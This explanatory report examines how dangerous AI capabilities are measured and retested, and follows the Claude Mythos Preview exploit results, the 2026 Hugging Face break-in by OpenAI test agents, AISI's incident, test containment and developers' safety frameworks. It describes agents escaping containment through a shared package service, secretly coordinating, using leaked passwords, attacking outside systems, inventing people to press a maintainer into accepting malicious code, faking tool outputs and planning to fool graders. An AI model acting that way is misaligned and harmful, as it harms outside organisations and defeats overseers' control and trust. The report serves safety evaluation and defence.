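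AISI also built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

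Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes important limits on this result: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. A developer that tracked only whole-network success would have seen the score go from zero to 100% between models, with no intermediate result to warn it that models were nearing this capability.

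### How falling prices use up a margin

A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable if more people can afford to use it well. This matters most under an actor standard.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today will cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. In just under 11 months, it would cost less than $1,000, the most that the novice in the earlier table of actors could spend, though the novice would still need the skill to get the result.

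The rate varies with the task. Roodman and Bye found falls of 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold in maths. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 25-fold a year on one maths benchmark and only 3-fold on another. In a second study it cites, token prices at a fixed level of performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold.

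The price of a given level of performance also falls fastest when that level is new, which is when a safety assessor is most likely to be examining it. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices initially fall 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the quarterly rate slows steadily between those points, the $10,000 result will cost about $270 after one year and $30 after two. A developer with a frontier model should therefore probably plan for prices to fall faster than the average. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and none of their five benchmarks covers cyberattacks or laboratory work.

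The saving usually comes from a newer, cheaper model that reaches the same score, so a developer can't protect its margin by keeping its own prices high. Other companies' open-weight models have the same effect. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a closed model is safe only because its developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, that protection may last for months before attackers can get a similar ability elsewhere.

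### When to test again

No reliable trend exists for how fast outsiders improve a fixed set of weights, so a developer can't choose a retest date by calculation alone. It needs a list of events that should prompt a new test, and a deadline for retesting if none of them happens. The table gives one possible list, based on how earlier results have gone out of date.

| Event after release | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to run first |
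|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new version of the model, even under the same name | The weights have changed | The whole test |
| Someone publishes a scaffold or training method that clearly beats the testers' setup on a related benchmark | Attackers can copy it | The dangerous tasks closest to success, with the new method |
| The product gains tools, longer memory, a larger token limit or a fine-tuning service | Outsiders can do more with the model than before | The tasks that the old limits cut short |
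| The cost of a given result falls tenfold | The tested budget no longer matches what the actor can afford | The capability curve, up to the new budget |
| A stronger model becomes available to the public | Its answers can serve as demonstrations for fine-tuning the old one | Fine-tuning on the new demonstrations |
| Someone steals or leaks the weights | The developer has lost control over use and modification | The worst-case fine-tuning test |
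| A new model lands well above the forecast | The margin rests on a trend that has broken | The margin calculation, then the test if the margin is now too small |
| A user gets the model to do something it failed to do in testing | The original elicitation missed something | That task, then others like it |

The Claude Mythos Preview that completed AISI's industrial range was a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of a model AISI had already reported on. A developer that retests only when it launches a model with a new name would have missed the improvement.

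The team doesn't need to run the full test for every event. It can keep a small set of tasks that the model almost solved and rerun those first. If the scores barely change, the old result probably still holds. If they rise by more than the margin allowed for that period, the team should rerun the full test and treat the model as above the threshold in the meantime.

To set the latest date for the next test, a developer can estimate how long the margin should last and halve it. Halving is a rule of thumb, but it leaves room for progress to speed up. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by about 40% in three months, and the models that followed improved faster still. If a model's successors should reach a cyber threshold in nine months, the next test would be due within four or five. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand)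 gave a similar timescale in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports their warning that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised that an organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

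A retest is most useful when the developer can still act on the result. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a smaller margin if they monitor how customers use a model and can stop risky enhancements, for example by restricting features or limiting how often someone can use it. The developer of a closed model can impose these restrictions the day after a bad result. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can use a retest only to warn defenders and guide the next release, so the margin on release day has to be large enough to cover all later gains.

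## Two surprises in practice: Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in

AI developers saw two jumps of this kind in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that wrote software exploits far more reliably than its predecessors. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for the same skill broke into another company's systems.

### The jump in writing exploits

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should forbid. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Mythos Preview as good at all three.

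They had previously asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran both models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the crashes the models caused on a five-level scale. The highest level Opus 4.6 reached was the third, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, which means full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

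To search for unknown flaws, Anthropic's team used essentially the same simple scaffold as in its earlier work: an isolated computer, Claude Code and a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw. The jump therefore came mainly from the new model, so it isn't an example of an inexpensive addition pushing an old model past a threshold. The new model did let less skilled people produce exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning, though Carlini and colleagues don't say how often this worked.

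Anthropic had no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the new model. Two such benchmarks appeared within weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published on 22 May, reports results from both.

ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8, the patch that fixed it, and up to 300 turns to write an exploit. A program checks how many of 16 intermediate abilities the exploit achieves, with full code execution (running any code the attacker likes) at the top. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw in the same scaffold, and the best result with a private scaffold was 2 flaws.

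ExploitGym is broader, with 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. In the standard version, agents have two hours per flaw and testers switch off some of the usual defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the flaw it was given, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Including successes through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36. The first count is a cleaner measure of one skill, but the second is probably more useful to a safety assessor, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

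Many ExploitGym tasks are also impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks.

Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both benchmarks itself, although the ExploitBench researchers checked the transcripts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an outside test of an early checkpoint, which succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack. A newer checkpoint did better still and was the first to complete AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower.

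| AISI test, up to 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, complete attacks | None | None | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of that range, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

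Neither range has active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Where the jump came from

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The ExploitBench results fit this account. All the models tested could trigger the flaws, and those from Opus 4.6 onwards made some progress towards an exploit, but only Mythos Preview reliably got past V8's inner line of defence. Every step of an exploit must work, so by the multiplication argument a moderate improvement at each step could produce a sudden jump in complete exploits.

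General improvement may not be the only cause, though. According to AISI, including Mythos Preview in METR's trend for software tasks shortens the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4. On AISI's cyber tasks, the model performed far above the trend. If general coding ability were the only cause, the two results would probably be more alike. However, neither suite has enough very long tasks to measure a model this strong precisely.

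Targeted training could account for the difference. Some outsiders suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, though no public evidence confirms this. Cyberattacks suit reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check whether an attack worked, there is plenty of public software to practise on, and a model that codes well will succeed often enough for the training to have something to reward. Anthropic's denial deserves weight because it knows what it trained the model on, but the phrase "not explicitly trained" would still fit a model that had trained heavily on related skills such as debugging.

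The answer affects how quickly others could catch up. If targeted training was the main cause, a group with suitable practice tasks might get similar results from an existing open-weight model. If the ability is a by-product, developers could produce it without noticing while building a better coding assistant.

Money is the remaining explanation, and it applies mostly to finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding.

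Success in Anthropic's searches for software flaws depended heavily on the number of attempts. Anthropic paid just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. This may be partly because curl had few flaws left to find. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this is weaker evidence than the curl result.

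Both cases involve finding flaws rather than exploiting them, and Anthropic's own test on open-source software shows the same split between the two. With one run per starting point, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, roughly twice as many as Opus 4.6. At the highest level, the count rose from zero for Opus 4.6 to ten for Mythos Preview.

Extra spending can't easily explain the gain in exploits, because ExploitBench gave every model the same number of turns and ExploitGym gave every model the same two hours. A turn or an hour may still cost more with a larger model. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

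General improvement probably explains much of the jump in exploits, and its effect was amplified because an exploit works only if every step is right. Extra spending probably explains much of the surge in discovered flaws. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much targeted training contributed.

### What Anthropic knew, and when

Anthropic had about a month of test results when it announced the model on 7 April. It gave access only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, under Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similar models became common. Fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found were fully fixed at the time.

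Epoch AI reports that the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and that Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. AISI's first published results were for the early checkpoint, so they understated the model that partners were already using. Some of the public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated arose because people were comparing GPT-5.5 with different versions of Mythos Preview.

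Whether Mythos Preview crossed a danger threshold before anyone measured it depends on what counts as measuring. Anthropic noticed the ability before a general release and restricted the model because of it, so its testing worked in the way that mattered most. But the ability existed before anyone could measure it precisely. A rule based on the public benchmarks of early April could have detected a score near the maximum, but not how far the model's ability exceeded what those benchmarks could measure. Results from harder benchmarks came more than six weeks after partners got access.

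A forecast would have done worse, because a developer that set its safety margin in March from Opus 4.6's near-zero success rate at writing exploits would have expected plenty of time. Anthropic caught the jump largely because it asked the model to attack real software, a task with no maximum score. Other assessors should keep at least one open-ended test like this for each dangerous ability, even though the results are hard to compare between models.

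The restriction provided only limited extra time. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By then, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the early checkpoint. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly stronger on cyber tasks.

### The break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It turned off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran tens of thousands of agents, some for days. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

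OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. But they all had access to an internal service that supplied software packages, and some discovered they could use it to leave each other notes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

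The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the same package service. They found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public, then exploited weaknesses in the platform. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

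The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that counts as the right answer to each task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to reject answers not obtained in the intended way, so they didn't submit it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks without attacking anyone.

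METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to steal. METR's explanation seems better supported, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

METR's conclusions about motive are less certain than its counts of agents and messages. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact confidential details, and the two sides agreed to limit it to seven questions. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

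### What the group could do that one agent could not

METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A lone agent could not run some of the experiments. For example, an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see what the grader did next. On the message board, agents nearing the end of their runs agreed to set up automatic messages that would report on the grader after their runs ended. Others risked failing their own tasks to test ideas for the group.

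Individual agents still made most of the important discoveries in the attack. One found the working Hugging Face passwords and, a day later, the first way to read files on the platform's servers. Another was the first to run commands there, about eleven hours later. The message board let hundreds of others start from each discovery instead of repeating it.

A simple calculation shows how much sharing discoveries could matter. Suppose a break-in needs three discoveries in a row, and one agent has a 1% chance of making each of them in the time it has. A lone agent succeeds once in a million attempts. With 1,200 agents working separately, there is about a 0.12% chance that any of them succeeds. If they share each discovery immediately, and enough of them have time left for the next step, the chance is over 99.9%.

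So a test that runs one agent many times and counts how often it succeeds can badly underestimate a group of agents that share what they learn. In this example, a tester who saw 1,200 separate failures would have no reason to expect the group to succeed.

The real advantage was probably smaller than in the example. The agents sometimes overwrote each other's work or fell into disputes, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the grader. METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. Kim and colleagues had found that teams often do worse than a single agent given the same amount of computation, and this group had an enormous amount of computation.

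To separate the effect of sharing information from the effect of using more agents, testers would need to run the same agents on the same token budget, with and without a shared message board. A cheaper version would use a few dozen agents on a closed cyber range and compare how many attack steps they complete with and without the board. Until they have such results, testers should not treat a single agent's failures as evidence that a large group would also fail.

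### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Agents were already leaving messages for each other in May, and one internal team noticed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

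The attack began within days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

Part of the problem began in training. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by getting around the limits of its environment, and did so more often as training went on. In one case, the agent could not complete a task with the tools provided, so it took over the machine to finish it. A model that has learned to do this will probably try it during a test too, especially if the test contains impossible tasks.

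OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more reasoning tokens. Testers need larger token budgets to measure what a model can do, but these also give the model more time to find a way out of the test.

### AISI's own incident

AISI had similar trouble in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

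In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to press a maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm. The agent also left public notes for other agents working on the same challenge, and some later agents found and used them.

AISI had given these agents internet access because a capable attacker would have it, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't have to break out. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and hadn't told the agents to stay away from outside targets. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had what they needed to solve it.

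AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July. Within about an hour, it had ended the runs and isolated the machines. AISI also stopped related evaluations and blocked its staff from using the most capable models. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and better checks that tasks are solvable. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

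The problem extended beyond these two organisations. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models, misconfigured an evaluation that was meant to be offline, so models could reach the public internet. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner also left internet access open. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that, as a result, fifteen outside systems downloaded malicious code that a Claude model had written for a test. It also reports that in another run, an internal version of Claude failed to break into its assigned target, then found and broke into a different system on the internet.

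Anthropic later resumed testing under new security rules. It blamed both the models' behaviour and the faulty setup, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Newer models may need just as much care. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out similar unsanctioned attacks, this time in simulations, where they could not reach anyone.

### What containment a test needs

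Containment used to be a minor part of test planning, because models that failed at most hacking tasks were unlikely to hack their way out. Testers now need to plan for a model that may be better at attacking computers than the people who built the test environment are at defending them. The table lists the main failures in these incidents and what could prevent each one.

| What went wrong | What the next test needs |
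|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared internal service | A separate copy of every service for each run, and a network block that the agent's own machine doesn't control |
| Testers left internet access open, on purpose or by mistake | No access unless someone has justified it, and a check from inside the test machine that outside connections fail |
| Impossible tasks pushed agents to look for other routes | A known solution to every task, which testers replay before the test |
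| Staff saw warnings and let the run continue, or noticed only afterwards | Live monitoring, and someone on duty who can stop every run and is expected to do so when in doubt |
| Agents found real passwords and used them | No real credentials in the test environment, and an alarm if an agent tries to use one |
| Agents altered the record of what they had done | A log that the agents can't reach |

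Tampering with the record can distort measurements of capability as well as the investigation. METR found false tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of these were small, obvious experiments, but an agent that can fake a command's output could also fake a success. Testers who rely on transcripts to tell real failures from spurious ones need a separate record of what the machine did.

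OpenAI now runs risky tests in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control. It is also expanding automated monitoring of agents' reasoning as they work, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event. Staff are expected to pause the run if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI based that estimate on applying the monitor to an incident it already understood, so the monitor may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before.

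Tighter containment can lead to under-elicitation. An attacker can look things up and download new tools, while an agent in a sealed environment can't. Testers can make up for some of this by providing saved copies of websites and a large library of tools. They can then run a set of harmless tasks with and without live internet access and measure how much the score drops without it. If it drops by six points, for example, they should allow at least that much in the safety margin for the dangerous tasks.

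Instructions can also reduce the risk. OpenAI found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when it used the scaffold and instructions from its public products. It did not report whether the agents' scores on the intended tasks changed. A tester could check this on a harmless range by adding a clear list of forbidden targets to the instructions. If the score stays the same, testers have little reason to leave the list out. They would still need a network block, because ExploitGym's instructions had also told agents to use only the intended flaw.

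Testers have to choose containment before they know how capable the model is. The safest approach is to assume the model is already above the threshold they are testing for, start with small budgets and single agents, and read the transcripts before allowing longer runs or more agents.

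## How developers have judged their own models

The company that built a model usually decides, after the tests, whether it is safe enough to release. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and explains how the company will respond when a model reaches one. For each major model, they also publish a system card, a long document that reports the test results. Outsiders can compare the two to see whether the company tested as thoroughly as it promised.

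### How Anthropic dropped its numbers

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer below each threshold, according to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The buffer was measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as extra computation. Anthropic also had to repeat the tests every three months, or sooner if effective compute grew fourfold.

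The sixfold buffer was small. If a model passed with exactly that buffer and effective compute then grew fourfold, only a factor of 1.5 was left for better elicitation. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules. It had finished the latest round of tests three days late, and said the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

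Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. But by Davidson and colleagues' estimates, step-by-step prompting alone could use up the whole buffer. The effect was probably smaller on Anthropic's 2024 models, which often reasoned in steps without being asked. Still, step-by-step prompting was among the cheapest techniques available, and an attacker would have tried those first.

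The new version of the policy replaced the numbers with general requirements to match the effort that adversaries would make and to estimate informally how much the model might improve before the next test. Anthropic said that specific methods go out of date and that evaluation science could not yet support a precise buffer. It also said the three-month timetable had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones, so it extended the interval to six months.

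Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from a model. The researchers had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so they had to test a version without safety training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to confirm that any failure came from the model and not from the design of the test. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it.

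Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and none of those testing rules appear in version 3.4, which took effect in July. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publish a Risk Report explaining its evidence and reasoning every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Readers now see more of Anthropic's reasoning, but they can no longer check its tests against a list of what it had agreed to do.

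The thresholds still describe the actors fairly well. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that wants to develop a new type. A tester could work out an actor standard from these descriptions, although the policy does not require it.

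Two of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, so the policy didn't require Anthropic to restrict the release of Mythos Preview, as the company acknowledged in the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic restricted it mainly because of the model's cyber abilities.

### What the other frameworks ask for

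In November 2026, OpenAI still classified its models by the levels in its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. A model can reach High or, above that, Critical. OpenAI says its tests should approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. It says testers should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and should fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

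According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It plans to combine cheap automated tests with less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, relies on early warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold low enough to warn the company that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Testers try to give the model the scaffolds and other additions that people are likely to build around it.

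| Framework | Whose effort testers must match | Further training | Margin | What prompts a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Realistic attackers, who may have stolen the weights | At least basic fine-tuning | Room for techniques open to a moderately resourced group | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No rule, though the misuse thresholds describe actors | No rule | No rule | No fixed trigger for tests, but a Risk Report every three to six months |
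| OpenAI, 2025 | The adversary in the threat model | A version that rarely refuses, plus fine-tuning if the weights will be public | No fixed size | A new frontier model, or a major change in how people can use an old one |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | People likely to build systems with the model | Scaffolds and "other augmentations" | An alert threshold below the dangerous level | Regular tests, more often if progress threatens the margin |

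All three companies began with fixed intervals for retesting and later dropped them. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, and Google DeepMind's 2024 policy aimed to retest at every sixfold increase or after three months of progress in fine-tuning. Fixed intervals were crude, since a new scaffold can change what a model does without any new training, but they let outsiders tell when a test was overdue.

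OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's version 2.2 differ most on the risk of stolen weights. OpenAI matches its elicitation to the access it expects people to have, so testers of a closed model don't have to fine-tune it for a dangerous task. This makes sense only if the company is confident that the weights are secure. Under its old rule, Anthropic assumed that weights could be stolen, but it required only basic fine-tuning as a minimum, well short of what a capable thief could do.

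OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss followed the framework on fine-tuning, but the simple scaffolds in the cyber tests fell short of the best available.

### An outside score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, compared twelve companies' AI safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

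The part of the assessment most relevant to elicitation is risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how a company sets an acceptable level of risk and turns it into measurable thresholds. SaferAI argues that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that companies should update their safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model stays the same. The median score for this part was 17%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 39%, the lowest such score among the four parts. SaferAI suggests that companies can copy good governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing the risk of frontier AI may still need to be developed.

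Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no stated way to measure them. SaferAI also objected to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise.

These scores measure whether a company has written a commitment down, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A developer with excellent testers and a vague policy would score badly. The assessment dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, so the 34% describes rules Anthropic no longer follows. SaferAI had already warned that some companies were weakening their commitments without clear justification. Anthropic did explain its rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections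 would set the pace. That is a reason not to promise to pause on its own while others continue, but it doesn't explain why a company would stop promising to fine-tune a model before testing it.

### What the latest system cards disclose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has the looser safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. The table shows what the developers and their outside testers have disclosed about the tests of the two newest flagship models, with Mythos Preview for comparison.

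| | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5.2 (November) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | One without safeguards, in some threshold tests | The one with looser safeguards, in a biology exercise | Several, with and without biological safeguards |
| Limits on a test | 100 million tokens per attempt on AISI's cyber ranges | 16 hours per biology task | 18 days from first access to final report, for an outside biology tester |
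| Outside testers | Government bodies and other groups | METR and AISI, among others | SecureBio on biology, AISI on cyberattacks |
| Developer's judgement | Catastrophic risk low, but less certain than before on automated research | Second biology threshold and automated research threshold not reached | Critical for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, High for AI self-improvement |
| Problems reported | Errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security | Trouble with tools during the biology exercise | An early version that rarely refused one kind of dangerous request |

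Anthropic asked teams to work on difficult biology problems with Mythos 5.2, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

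The teams also reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model. These issues are close to what METR calls spurious failures, because an attacker with a better setup might not have them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required testers to rule out such problems as the explanation for a result before relying on it. Anthropic could have fixed the tools and repeated the exercise with a few teams to see whether the feasibility scores rose.

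Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the second biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic never explained what score would have put it above. This makes it harder to tell whether the tool problems affected the decision. A small improvement in the setup could have changed the decision if the cut-off were 4 out of 10, but probably not if it were 8.

Anthropic's judgement about automated research depended even more on how it defined the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks the model should have counted as crossing the threshold. The threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing overall rate would not count, even if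 progress would have been far slower without AI. A model could therefore give research a large boost and still fall below the threshold if other sources of progress were declining.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this definition, which is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But it revised the threshold in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". While the company is still redefining the threshold, better elicitation can't settle whether a model has crossed it.

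Anthropic had been losing confidence in these judgements. In February 2026, it said that ruling out that Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April, it was less confident about Mythos Preview than about any previous model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also reports that the company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic judged that these errors posed no significant risk for Mythos Preview, but that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

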